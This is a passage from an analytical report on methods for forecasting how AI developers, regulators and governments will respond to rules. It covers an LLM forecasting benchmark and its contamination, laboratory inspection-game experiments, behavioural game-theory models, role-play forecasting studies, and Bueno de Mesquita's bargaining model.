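All these scores may be too high because a language model can reproduce an outcome from its training data instead of forecasting it. Le and colleagues' main model was supposedly trained on text only up to September 2021, yet it correctly answered four of six direct questions about outcomes from 2023 or later. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered all six correctly. A version in which agents hold discussions scored 0.96 on predicting passage, but Le and colleagues discount that score as contaminated. Removing the contamination is difficult because bills too recent to be in a model's training data have rarely had time to fail, and the researchers found only three usable failures.

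Public records also omit private negotiation. Le and colleagues reconstructed legislators and leading AI developers fairly well, because both leave detailed records, but did worse with regulators and ordinary companies. A developer that quietly weakened its testing after a new rule would appear in the benchmark to have complied or done nothing.

Le and colleagues also simulated 13 actors affected by the American chip export controls of October 2022, including both governments, Nvidia and Chinese chip makers. Almost none of the agents changed position over ten rounds of argument. When the agents could make deals, they formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both an American and a Chinese actor. After the researchers instructed each agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions did. They accept that the instruction caused the difference. A government that wanted to know whether China would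 negotiate over chips could therefore get either answer by changing the prompt. The models' training data also probably included accounts of what happened after 2022.

Le and colleagues have recorded 68 forecasts for bills that were still pending, which they will score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. This will be a cleaner test because the forecasts can't rely on memory of the outcomes, but it covers whether bills will pass, not how developers will respond if they do.

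## Laboratory tests of how people play strategic games

Most formal models of regulation rest on guesses about what the players want. Experimenters avoid much of this guesswork by paying people to play a game with known payoffs, then comparing their choices with an exact prediction. They have done this for a simple game between an inspector and a possible offender, and for hundreds of more abstract games.

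### The inspection game

The inspection game from the earlier sections is between a developer, which saves 80 million euros by violating a rule but loses 600 million if caught, and a regulator, which decides whether to inspect. Suppose that inspecting costs the regulator 20 million and that catching a violation is worth 100 million to it. The payoffs in millions, with the developer's first, are:

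| | Regulator inspects | Regulator doesn't inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Developer violates | −520, 80 | 80, 0 |
| Developer complies | 0, −20 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium, because one player would always gain by switching. In equilibrium, each player therefore chooses at random, with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between their options.

If the developer violates with probability *v*, the regulator's expected payoff is 100*v* − 20 from inspecting and 0 from not inspecting. These are equal when *v* = 20/100 = 0.2. The developer is still indifferent between violating and complying when the probability of inspection is 80/600, or about 0.13.

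In the earlier example, doubling the fine halves the inspection rate but leaves the violation rate at 0.2, because the fine isn't part of the regulator's payoffs. To reduce violations, a government would have to change those payoffs. For example, if an inspection cost 10 million instead of 20 million, the violation rate would fall to 0.1.

The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument in 1989, using the inspection game to illustrate the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". People commit this fallacy when they treat a contest with an opponent who reacts to them as if they were deciding alone (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025, *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*).

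### What happened when experimenters raised the fine

*Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (Rauhut 2009) tested this prediction with 196 people. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker 2009) describes the design in more detail. The participants earned money in a quiz, and then half became inspectors while the other half could steal. In each of 30 rounds, a computer formed new groups of two potential thieves, who could steal from each other, and two inspectors, who each watched one potential thief.

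A theft gained the thief 5 points and cost the victim 10. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15, and the order varied between sessions. In equilibrium, people should steal half the time (5/10) at either fine, and inspections should fall from 83 percent (5/6) at the lower fine to 20 percent (5/25) at the higher one.

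When the fine was higher, inspectors inspected less often, as game theory predicts, even though they neither paid nor received the fine. But inspections fell by less than predicted. Thefts also fell, as most people would expect, and the fine had a stronger effect on thefts than on inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters crime because people aren't fully rational.

In another experiment, with 200 people, Rauhut (2015, *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*) tested the other half of the theory by giving inspectors stronger incentives. In equilibrium, this should reduce crime and leave inspections unchanged. Crime fell as predicted, but inspections rose. The theory predicts that people respond only to their opponent's payoffs, but in both experiments they also responded to their own.

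Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2014) also found in *Encouraging Compliance* that fines reduce violations. Their experiment doesn't test Tsebelis's claim, however, because the standard theory predicts that fines will work in their game. A fine can lower the equilibrium violation rate if it changes the inspector's payoffs, for instance because the inspector keeps part of it. If the regulator in the example above kept a tenth of each fine, catching a violation would be worth 160 million with the original fine and 220 million with the doubled one. The violation rate would then fall from 12.5 to about 9 percent. A government that wants higher fines to deter developers may therefore need to consider who receives them.

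The same experiment tested bonuses for compliance. The players were workers, who chose between high and low effort, and employers, who could inspect them. Someone who thinks only about their own payoff should comply more often to earn the bonus, whereas the standard theory predicts that bonuses lead to more violations. *Bankers, beware*, a research briefing by Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, reports that bonuses did not make people work harder and that the two sides together earned 19 percent more with fines than with bonuses.

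Players can get close to equilibrium without working it out. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* compares chimpanzees with people in competitive games, including the inspection game. The chimpanzees' choice rates differed from equilibrium by 0.02 on average, and the people's by 0.13. So if a regulator and a developer behaved as the theory predicts, that would be little evidence that either had reasoned strategically.

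Imitation could also explain why fines deter. In a very large population of imitators, the average violation rate doesn't depend on the fine, but Ishikawa and Fontanari found that the fine matters in small populations. Random fluctuations there eventually eliminate either crime or compliance, and crime is more likely to disappear if the fine is high or barely above the gain from crime than if it is in between. Rauhut's low fine was barely above the gain from theft, but theft was more common with it than with the high fine. This is only weak evidence against the model, because the model describes the long run and people played just 15 rounds at each fine.

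### Mistakes and limited reasoning

Researchers have developed two main alternatives to equilibrium for predicting what people do in games, one that allows for mistakes and one that allows for limited reasoning.

Quantal response models assume that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, and that they make costly mistakes less often than cheap ones. If *u(a)* is the expected payoff of option *a*, the probability of choosing it is

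*P(a)* = exp(*λu(a)*) / Σ exp(*λu(b)*),

where the sum covers every available option *b*. The number *λ* measures precision. At *λ* = 0, people choose at random, and as *λ* grows, they approach perfect calculation. If one of two options is worth 2 points more than the other and *λ* is 0.5, people choose it 73 percent of the time. In a quantal response equilibrium, each player responds in this way to the other's actual probabilities, including the mistakes.

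Applying this to Rauhut's experiment with *λ* = 0.5, a value picked for illustration and not fitted to his data, gives:

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Thefts, Nash equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Thefts, quantal response | 63% | 30% |
| Thefts, observed | Above 50% | Below 50% |
| Inspections, Nash equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
| Inspections, quantal response | 66% | 27% |
| Inspections, observed | Below 83% | Above 20% |

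The quantal response model correctly predicts the direction of all four deviations for any positive *λ*, but the size of the predicted effect depends on *λ*. A regulator could therefore use the model to predict that a higher fine will deter violations, but would need data to predict by how much.

Level-*k* models assume that people calculate correctly but think only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on. In Rauhut's experiment, a level-1 thief expects the inspector to inspect half the time, so the expected fine is 3 points when the fine is low and 12.5 points when it is high. Stealing gains 5 points, so this thief steals only when the fine is low. Limited reasoning can therefore also explain why higher fines deter theft.

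In the developer's game, more reasoning can lead to less compliance. A level-1 developer expects a fine of 300 million on average and complies. A level-2 developer expects the regulator to inspect and also complies. But a level-2 regulator expects compliance and doesn't inspect. A level-3 developer anticipates this and violates the rule. Doubling the fine changes none of these choices.

The cognitive hierarchy model is similar, but each player responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one below. It usually assumes that the share of players at level *m* follows a Poisson distribution,

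*f(m)* = e^(−*τ*) *τ^m* / *m*!,

where *τ* is the average number of steps. Colin Camerer and colleagues, who proposed the model in 2004, recommended a *τ* of 1.5, which makes 22 percent of people level 0, 33 percent level 1 and 25 percent level 2.

### Forecasting play in unseen games

Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, compared how well these models predicted people's choices in games that had not been used to fit them. They combined ten sets of experiments, with 13,863 choices in 142 two-player games. They fitted each model to nine tenths of the games, scored the probabilities it gave to people's choices in the remaining tenth, and repeated this with different divisions of the games.

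Wright and Leyton-Brown first had to modify the Nash equilibrium model. In 82 percent of the games, somebody chose an action that no equilibrium allowed, and a single such choice would have given the model the worst possible score. They therefore assumed that players sometimes choose at random. The modified model still predicted worse than all five alternatives on the combined data, and on eight of the ten separate data sets.

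Quantal level-*k*, which combines mistakes with limited reasoning, predicted best of the five models. Models with only limited reasoning predicted better on some data sets and models with only mistakes did better on others, so each idea seems to capture something the other misses. Wright and Leyton-Brown then built a simpler combination that predicted even better.

The scores can make these models look more accurate than they are. The combined data were about 10^90 times as likely under the cognitive hierarchy model as under random choice. But over 10,000 choices, a model can reach a ratio of about 10^86 by giving each actual choice only 1.02 times its probability under random choice.

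The fitted numbers can also be misleading. Wright and Leyton-Brown estimated that *τ* was between 0.51 and 0.59, far below the recommended 1.5. Taken literally, a *τ* of 0.55 would mean that 58 percent of people choose at random. The estimate is probably this low because the cognitive hierarchy model doesn't allow for mistakes, so it classifies anyone who makes one as a random player.

A model can beat equilibrium and still miss much of what is predictable. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed to measure this with

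completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error).

Predicting the most common choice in each game gave an estimate of the lowest achievable error. On 359 games with three options per player, these predictions were wrong 41 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for the cognitive hierarchy model and 66 percent for random guessing. The model therefore achieved 17 of the possible 25 percentage points of improvement over guessing, a completeness of 68 percent. Its completeness was 97 percent on 175 games in which one option was much better than the others against an opponent choosing at random.

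In all of these games, the cognitive hierarchy model predicted the level-1 action, which is the one that works best against an opponent who picks at random. A forecaster could therefore do just as well as the model by assuming that people choose that action. However, Fudenberg and colleagues trained and tested the models on the same games, so these figures don't show how well the models would predict play in new games.

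They also examined how 179 students valued gambles, which matters here because an unreliable inspector turns a violation into a gamble. The baseline prediction was that students would value each gamble at its average payout. Expected utility theory, which also allows for risk aversion, was only 11 percent complete. Prospect theory, in which people also misjudge probabilities and treat losses differently from gains, was 95 percent complete. So people can depart from full rationality in predictable ways even without an opponent to outguess.

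Assuming equilibrium can also lead a forecaster to infer the wrong payoffs from past behaviour. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, had people play 24 games with randomly drawn payoffs. They then rewrote each payoff as a payment plus some units of a good, whose value per unit they chose, and tested whether different models could recover that value from people's choices. When the value was 5, estimates that assumed Nash equilibrium were off by an average of about ten times the true value. When it was 80, they were off by 20 percent. A regulator who assumed equilibrium could similarly misjudge how much a developer values being first.

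The best models added non-strategic players, who follow simple rules without predicting what others will do. They might choose the option with the highest possible payoff, the best worst case, the fairest outcome or the largest combined payoff. In the inspection game, a developer that considers only its highest possible payoff violates the safety rules, while one that considers only its worst case complies.

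Chui and colleagues conclude that modelling non-strategic play accounts for most of the improvement, both in predicting choices and in estimating values, but their results for values are more mixed. Models with only non-strategic players were off by 11 to 14 percent, and ordinary quantal response, which has no such players, was off by 10 to 14 percent. Combining a strategic model with the simple non-strategic rules reduced the errors to between 5 and 8 percent. People seem to mix strategic and non-strategic play, so a forecaster should model both.

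### Types of player

If people follow simple rules, they may follow the same ones in different games, which would make their dispositions useful for forecasting. Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues tested this with 541 visitors to a fair in Barcelona, who each made about 15 decisions (*Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games*, 2016). In every game, two players each chose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each got 10 points; if both defected, each got 5. If only one defected, the defector got between 5 and 15 points and the cooperator between 0 and 10, depending on the game.

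A clustering algorithm, which groups people with similar behaviour, found four types with recognisable rules. Optimists (20 percent) aimed for the highest possible payoff, and pessimists (21 percent) chose the best worst case. Envious players (30 percent) avoided getting less than the other person, and trustful players (17 percent) nearly always cooperated. The remaining 12 percent behaved almost randomly. The rules predict these choices in four example games:

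| Lone defector gets | Lone cooperator gets | Optimist | Pessimist | Envious | Trustful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 8 | 3 | Cooperate | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| 12 | 7 | Defect | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| 12 | 3 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

Across all the games, people cooperated 49 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent that equilibrium predicts, but only because opposite errors in different games cancelled out. People cooperated 29 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, like the last row, where equilibrium predicts no cooperation at all. In games like the first row, cooperating is always better for oneself, yet people did so only 80 percent of the time.

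Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues found no purely rational type, and they consider optimists and pessimists far from rational. That judgement is a little harsh, because optimists always choose the best response to someone who cooperates, and pessimists the best response to someone who defects. Both pursue their own interests competently but don't adjust their beliefs to the game. Envious players also have a stable goal, though it isn't to earn as much as possible. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence against full rationality than against consistency.

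In *Optimal prediction of decisions and model selection in social dilemmas*, Cobo-López, Godoy-Lorite and colleagues (2018) used the same data to test how well types predict individual choices. They fitted models to four fifths of the decisions and used them to predict the rest. Their baseline model, which sorted people into types much as the 2016 study had and games into the four standard kinds from game theory, predicted 68.3 percent of those decisions correctly.

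They compared this with block models, which sort players and games into groups simultaneously, inferring the game groups from the data. These models were right 71.4 percent of the time if each person followed a single strategy, and 74.4 percent if people could mix several. The games were grouped by the difference between the payoffs to a lone defector and a lone cooperator, not by their equilibria. Most people were best described as mixing three strategies, so their dispositions were less fixed than the idea of types suggests.

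This is evidence that people don't see games as theorists do, but Cobo-López and colleagues didn't compare their models directly with an equilibrium forecast. A rough calculation from the 2016 averages suggests that such a forecast would sometimes do well. It would be right 71 percent of the time in prisoner's dilemmas, where it always predicts defection, and 80 percent of the time in games like the one in the first row, where it always predicts cooperation.

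Predicting the most common choice in each of the four kinds of game would be right about 66 percent of the time, compared with 68.3 percent when using types. Most of the accuracy comes from knowing the game, and knowing the person adds a few points. This suggests that a regulator would do better to predict a developer's behaviour from its incentives first, then adjust the prediction using its record. The types are based on a single sitting, so the data show that people behave similarly across games but not that they would behave similarly a year later.

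### From the laboratory to developers and governments

A regulator wants to predict decisions very unlike those in any experiment. Isaiah Andrews, Drew Fudenberg and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (2025). They fitted models to how one group of people valued gambles and tested them on data from other experiments. Machine-learning models predicted better within an experiment, but economic models predicted more reliably in new ones. A model with a few sensible assumptions about behaviour may therefore be safer for predicting responses to a new rule than one that closely fits the old data.

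Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, tried to combine the two approaches. They gave GPT-4o, a language model, instructions based on level-*k* reasoning and adjusted them to match how people had played a simple game. Each player asks for an amount of money between 11 and 20 and receives it, plus a bonus if the request is exactly one less than the other player's. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 asks for 19, one who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on.

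Manning and Horton then defined a population of 883,320 new games, drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play them. In the average game, their agents gave people's actual choices 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o did without the instructions, 1.48 times as much as cognitive hierarchy did and 1.38 times as much as Nash equilibrium did. Instructions based on personality types or historical figures had sometimes matched people's choices in the original game just as well, but failed on variants of it. So matching past behaviour isn't enough to predict choices in new games, and it helps if the model contains a plausible reason for the behaviour.

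The smaller advantage over equilibrium suggests that equilibrium predicted these games slightly better than cognitive hierarchy did, the reverse of what Wright and Leyton-Brown found. The ranking of models may therefore depend on the games. Random sampling justifies applying Manning and Horton's results to the other 881,820 games in their population, but not to a dispute between a developer and a regulator, which isn't in that population.

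The numbers in these models are especially hard to transfer. In the quantal response model, multiplying all payoffs by a constant has the same effect as multiplying *λ* by it. With a *λ* estimated from games played for cents, the model would therefore predict almost no mistakes when a 600 million euro fine is at stake. People may well be more careful when more is at stake, but an experiment with small payments can't show how much more. The numbers may also change when the rules do, as Lucas warned about economic policy.

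Expertise doesn't necessarily bring people closer to full rationality. Wright and Leyton-Brown note that equilibrium predicted play surprisingly well in one experiment, possibly because the players were advanced finance and accounting students. But they also cite evidence that it often fails to describe how even professional game theorists play.

In *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck and colleagues tested more relevant experts, 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in areas such as international diplomacy. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can accept the split or reject it, which leaves both with nothing. A player who cares only about money should accept any positive offer. The leaders were more likely than students and the general public to reject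 low offers, and the more experienced leaders tended to demand even more. If governments negotiate over AI chips in the same way, one might reject a deal that would benefit it because it considers the deal unfair.

Companies and governments also decide in groups, which seem to fit the rational model better than individuals do. Gary Charness and Matthias Sutter reviewed the experiments in *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions* (2012) and concluded that groups usually behave more as game theory predicts for self-interested players. They may need practice, though. In *The Decision Maker Matters* (2005), Martin Kocher and Sutter studied a game in which players try to guess a fraction of everyone's average guess, and found that groups did no better than individuals at first but learned faster.

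This matters for fines because the people in Rauhut's experiment played as individuals and, by his analysis, learned slowly. If developers and regulators learn faster, a higher fine might reduce violations at first and then lose some of its effect as inspections decline. Experimenters could test this by having legal teams and officials play the inspection game for many rounds at two different fines. However, everyone in the laboratory would know the payoffs, whereas a real regulator can only estimate what a violation is worth to a developer.

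## Forecasts of real political decisions checked against outcomes

A few researchers have compared forecasting methods on real strikes, takeovers, border crises and European laws, although it may take years to learn whether a forecast of a real dispute was right. None of these disputes was about AI, but most involved organisations with a lot to lose, so they are closer to a dispute over a safety rule than laboratory games played for small sums are.

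### Students against game theorists

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, compared three ways of predicting how real disputes ended. Forecasters read a short description of a dispute, often with the names changed, and chose the most likely decision from a list of about three to six. The first group, mostly students, used their judgement. The second group consisted of 21 game theorists, out of 558 experts Green emailed. The third group, also mostly students, were each given a role, such as union negotiator or mediator, and acted out the dispute together, often for up to an hour. The decision they reached counted as their forecast.

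Green (2005), in *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, later added three disputes and dropped one. These are the percentages of correct forecasts in the combined data:

| Dispute | Chance | Unaided students | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
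| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Telephone company takeover | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Steel company investment | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grievance | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq and Syria over river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The game theorists and the unaided students were both right 31 percent of the time, barely better than chance, while the role-players were right 62 percent of the time. (Green's working paper *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (2004) had reported 32 percent for the unaided students.) Before giving talks on the subject, Green and a colleague asked 77 academics, students, managers and others how accurate they expected each method to be. The median answers put game theorists first at 50 percent, followed by role-players at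 40 percent and unaided novices at 30 percent.

Role-players did better than game theorists in all eight disputes, which would happen about once in 256 tries if the two methods were equally good. A single role-play is still often wrong, so it helps to run several. The most common role-play decision matched the real one in seven of the eight disputes, while the game theorists' most common choice matched it in three.

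Green also describes Contact Energy, a New Zealand electricity company that wanted to predict how its competitors would behave after the government split up the state generator. Its executives role-played the new market, found that the result contradicted their ideas of how competitors would and should behave, and ignored it. One manager later told Green that the exercise "had already foretold the future". That is only one person's recollection, but the company faced much the same problem as an AI regulator, which has to predict how firms will behave under an arrangement new to all of them.

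### Why acting out a dispute might help

Green thinks role-play produces more accurate forecasts because it represents a dispute more realistically. In a dispute, each side reacts to the other. For example, a developer might offer a summary of its safety tests, the regulator might reject it and threaten a fine, and the developer might then offer the full results to a private auditor. Someone who only reads about the dispute has to imagine every step, and an early mistake makes the later steps wrong too. Role-players only have to react to what the other side has done.

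The extra information in the role descriptions doesn't seem to explain the difference, because people in earlier experiments who received those descriptions but didn't act them out forecast no better. Thinking through how each party would see the situation doesn't seem to be enough either. In Green and Scott Armstrong's 2011 study of nine disputes, students who did this were right 33 percent of the time and naval postgraduates 31 percent, compared with 28 percent for chance and 60 percent for groups that acted out the disputes.

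The method assumes only that people in the same position tend to react in similar ways, whatever their reasons, so the role-players didn't need to be rational or to resemble the people they played. It therefore forecasts from behavioural dispositions, though these belong to the role more than to the person. The method is attractive for new rules because a regulator can role-play a rule before any developer has a record under it. The regulator should probably use people rather than language models as role-players, since role-play made the language-model forecasts in GPS-BENCH worse.

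### Objections to the role-play studies

Critics of the 2002 study suggested that game theory might suit other kinds of dispute better. Green therefore chose three new disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast, such as a new competitor entering a market or a contest over a shared resource. Game theorists' accuracy rose from 26 percent on the old disputes to 39 percent on the new ones, but unaided students also improved, from 27 to 33 percent, and role-players remained well ahead at 63 percent. The 39 percent average is very uncertain because only seven or eight game theorists forecast each new dispute, and their accuracy ranged from 0 to 75 percent. Green accepts that eight disputes are a small sample and that he can't show they are representative.

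For six of the eight disputes, someone compiled the list of possible decisions after the dispute had ended, so it was sure to include something close to the real outcome. A regulator drafting a new rule can't be sure that their list will. Compiling the lists afterwards made the task easier for every group, so it doesn't explain the role-players' lead, but 62 percent is probably too optimistic for a live dispute.

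The most serious objection is to Green's definition of game theory as whatever game theorists do when someone gives them a practical forecasting problem. In the 2002 study, the game theorists spent an average of just under 40 minutes on each dispute. Five economics students then rated how far their explanations applied game theory, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average rating was 2.2. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School (not the Armstrong of the AI race model), defended the comparison in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002). He argued that it was realistic because a client who hires a game theorist also depends on that person's ability to match the theory to the case. He also pointed out that experience and extra time hadn't made the game theorists more accurate.

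This is a good defence of the study as a test of advisers, but it doesn't make the study a test of game-theoretic models. Green acknowledges there is no evidence that any of the game theorists built one. His results are a reason not to rely on a game theorist's quick opinion about how a developer will respond to a rule, but they provide little evidence about how well a carefully built equilibrium model would have done.

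The dispute that Green dropped in 2005 was the only one in which role-players were less accurate than game theorists. In it, a drug company's board had to decide what to do about Panalba, an antibiotic that had harmed some users. Game theorists were right about this dispute 84 percent of the time, role-players 76 percent and unaided judges 34 percent. With Panalba included, the 2002 averages were 37 percent for game theorists, 64 percent for role-players and 28 percent for unaided judgement. Armstrong excluded it because the consumers weren't present, so the board had no opposing party to interact with. Excluding it lowered the average to 28 percent for game theorists and 61 percent for role-players.

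Dropping the one case that role-play lost looks suspicious, but Armstrong had already argued in 2001 that role-play suits disputes in which the parties interact. Green's explanation also draws on the economist Herbert Gintis, who holds that people act out of calculated self-interest in anonymous dealings but not when they deal with each other directly. If that is right, assuming simple self-interest might predict well whether a developer releases a model that could harm strangers, while role-play would better predict how it negotiates with a regulator over disclosure. However, a single case about one drug company is very thin evidence for this.

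The researchers also weren't neutral. Armstrong had written or adapted four of the six original disputes, supplied much of the data, and believed in role-play before the study began. With the editor's permission, he told Green that the journal would accept the 2002 paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers' substantive concerns. Armstrong reports this arrangement himself and invites researchers who believe in game theory to repeat the study.

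### A bargaining model with three inputs

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University (not the co-author of the Chicago race model), built a formal model and has used it to make forecasts since the early 1980s. The original version needs three numbers for each actor. Position is where the actor currently stands on a scale of possible outcomes, influence is how far it could sway the others if everyone tried as hard as they could, and salience is how high a priority the issue is for it. Bueno de Mesquita gets the numbers by interviewing experts, but he does not ask them what they think will happen, according to Science News' *Mathematical Fortune-Telling*.

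As a made-up example, suppose a government is deciding how many days of outside testing a new AI model must undergo before release.

| Actor | Position (days) | Influence | Salience | Influence × salience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0 | 40 | 0.75 | 30 |
| Corporate customers | 80 | 50 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Regulator | 100 | 50 | 0.9 | 45 |

Two simple forecasts need no game theory. The weighted mean of the positions, using the last column as weights, is (30 × 0 + 25 × 80 + 45 × 100)/100 = 65 days. The weighted median is the position at which the weights, added up from the lowest position, pass half the total. Here it is 80 days, because the developer has 30 of the 100 units and adding the customers' 25 brings the sum to 55.

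In the bargaining model, each actor also considers whether to challenge each of the others. Scholz, Calbert and Smith, in *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, pieced together the formulas from his publications. Each actor backs the side closer to its own position, and its support is its weight multiplied by how much closer that side is. The challenger's chance of winning is its side's share of the total support. If the developer challenges the regulator, whose position is 100 days from its own, the developer's support is 30 × 100 = 3,000 and the regulator's is 45 × 100 = 4,500. The customers are 60 days closer to the regulator than to the developer, so they add 25 × 60 = 1,500 to the regulator's side. The developer's chance of winning is 3,000/9,000, or one third.

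The target might not resist, and the model uses its salience as the probability that it does. If actors are neutral about risk and expect nothing to change without a challenge, the formulas reduce to a simple condition. A challenge is worthwhile if

salience of target × (1 − chance of winning) < 0.5.

The left-hand side is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 for the developer against the regulator, so the developer doesn't challenge. It is 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25 for the regulator against the developer, so the regulator does challenge. The developer will also challenge its customers. Its chance of winning a contest with them is only 0.3, but they care less about the issue and resist only half the time, so the left-hand side is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35.

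After the challenges, actors revise their positions and a new round begins. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) describes a more elaborate version in which actors make offers, compromise or try to coerce each other. They don't know whether a rival prefers coercion to compromise or would retaliate, so they start with even odds on both questions and update them as they learn more.

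The new version also gives each actor a fourth number, called resolve, which runs from 0 for an actor that would never compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal. An offer is credible if the target would give in to coercion, or if the distance between the offer and the target's position, as a percentage of the scale, is below the target's resolve score. Suppose the regulator offers the developer 60 days and the customers offer 40. If the developer's score is 50, only the 40-day offer is credible and the developer moves to 40. If its score is 70, both offers are credible and it moves to their weighted mean, (45 × 60 + 25 × 40)/70, or about 53 days. The game ends when another round would leave the actors worse off in total.

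The model assumes much less than full rationality with equilibrium. Actors look only one round ahead, and the model solves a separate game for each pair instead of one game for everyone. Bueno de Mesquita also has to add what he calls "arbitrary heuristic rules", for instance to decide when the bargaining stops. He considers these concessions necessary to make pure theory usable in practice.

### What the 90 percent counted

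Accounts of the model often put its accuracy at 90 percent. The figure comes from Stanley Feder, a CIA analyst who tested and used the model. Bueno de Mesquita cites Feder's evaluations for an accuracy of about 90 percent in more than 1,700 cases, but adds that the meaning of this figure "is not as clear as I would like", because most of the assessments don't include an explanation of how accuracy was measured.

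Feder's 1995 assessment, as Bueno de Mesquita describes it, distinguished forecasts that were on target, meaning roughly right, from more precise ones that hit the bull's-eye. The model and the CIA analysts who supplied its inputs were both on target about 90 percent of the time, but the model hit the bull's-eye about 60 percent of the time, about twice as often as the analysts. Feder also reported that when the two disagreed, the model proved right. The 60 percent figure is therefore evidence that the model beats experts, but the better-known 90 percent figure is not.

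Even that comparison has a weakness, because part of the model's lead may come from forcing a precise answer. In a magazine profile on the website of the Hoover Institution, where Bueno de Mesquita is a fellow, Feder says that the analysts' forecasts were vague even when they were right. A model that produces a number can hit a bull's-eye more easily than an analyst who writes that a government will probably make some concessions. The CIA did make the forecasts before the events, which is a great strength.

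Much of the model's accuracy may also come from its inputs. The game theorist Branislav Slantchev told Science News that anyone with all this information "should be able to predict fairly well" how an issue would end. He thinks the model does better than the experts mainly because it removes their ideology and cultural prejudices. If so, a simpler formula with the same inputs might do just as well.

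The psychologist Philip Tetlock objected that a 90 percent hit rate means little without a baseline, since anyone can predict that it won't rain in Phoenix. In *Judging Judgment*, Bueno de Mesquita (2010) replied by listing questions that the model had addressed, such as whether the Italian government would fall over wage indexing and who would succeed Ayatollah Khomeini in Iran. His Iranian forecast, published in 1984, named Khamenei and Rafsanjani, although Khomeini had chosen someone else. The two took over when Khomeini died in 1989. These questions were clearly harder than predicting the weather in Phoenix, but listing them doesn't provide a baseline, because a forecaster who always predicted "no change" might also have got many of them right.

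Bueno de Mesquita ran one test against that baseline. He gave his newer model 1980 data on about 100 countries and had it predict how democratic each would be every year up to 2008. Predicting no change was more accurate until about 1990, and the model was more accurate afterwards. This result is less impressive because he built the model when nearly all of these outcomes were known. Many countries also became more democratic after the Cold War, so simply forecasting a general drift towards democracy might have beaten "no change" too.

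Outsiders had trouble checking any of this because Bueno de Mesquita's former firm owned the original code. Scholz and colleagues, who worked for Australia's defence research organisation, complain of "significant errors and obfuscations" in the published descriptions. They eventually reproduced his published results closely enough to be satisfied that they understood the model, but raised concerns about its sensitivity and about whether its rounds converge. They also note that Bueno de Mesquita hasn't publicly described how he collects and interprets the experts' answers.

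One of his published examples shows how sensitive a forecast can be to these inputs. Ten European countries had to decide when emission standards for medium-sized cars would take effect, and each wanted 4, 7 or 10 years. With the published inputs, the weighted median before any bargaining is 7 years. If an expert had put Greece's salience at 60 instead of 70, the median would have been 10 years, while the weighted mean would have stayed at about 7.4. Probably no one can measure a country's interest in car emissions to within ten points, so forecasters using this kind of model should rerun it with slightly different inputs, as Bueno de Mesquita says he does.

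### Compromise against strategy in the European Union

European Union decisions provided the fairest test of whether modelling strategic calculation predicts outcomes better than the inputs alone. In *The European Union Decides* (2006), Robert Thomson and colleagues compared a range of models on 162 issues. Experts had scored every actor's position on each issue from 0 to 100, so all the models could use the same information. Christopher Achen, who took part in the project, found that the weighted mean of the initial positions did at least as well as any of the more complicated models.

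Bueno de Mesquita's 2011 evaluation reused these data and added nine issues for which experts had also estimated resolve. The table gives the average error in points on the 100-point scale, treating all actors as equally influential:

| Forecast | All 162 issues | 37 issues with no existing EU policy to fall back on | Nine issues with resolve data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 22.5 | 19.4 | 11.8 |
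| Weighted median | 28.2 | 19.8 | 29.4 |
| Original bargaining model | 30.2 | 29.4 | 21.5 |
| New bargaining model | 22.8 | 16.9 | 8.9 |

The original model, reputed to be 90 percent accurate, has the largest error in the first two columns and the second largest in the last. If the outcomes were spread evenly over the scale, always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points, or more if many outcomes lay at the ends. An earlier evaluation of 21 European Community decisions produced what the Hoover Institution's profile calls an "astounding 97 percent", which is difficult to reconcile with an average error of 30 points in the larger test.

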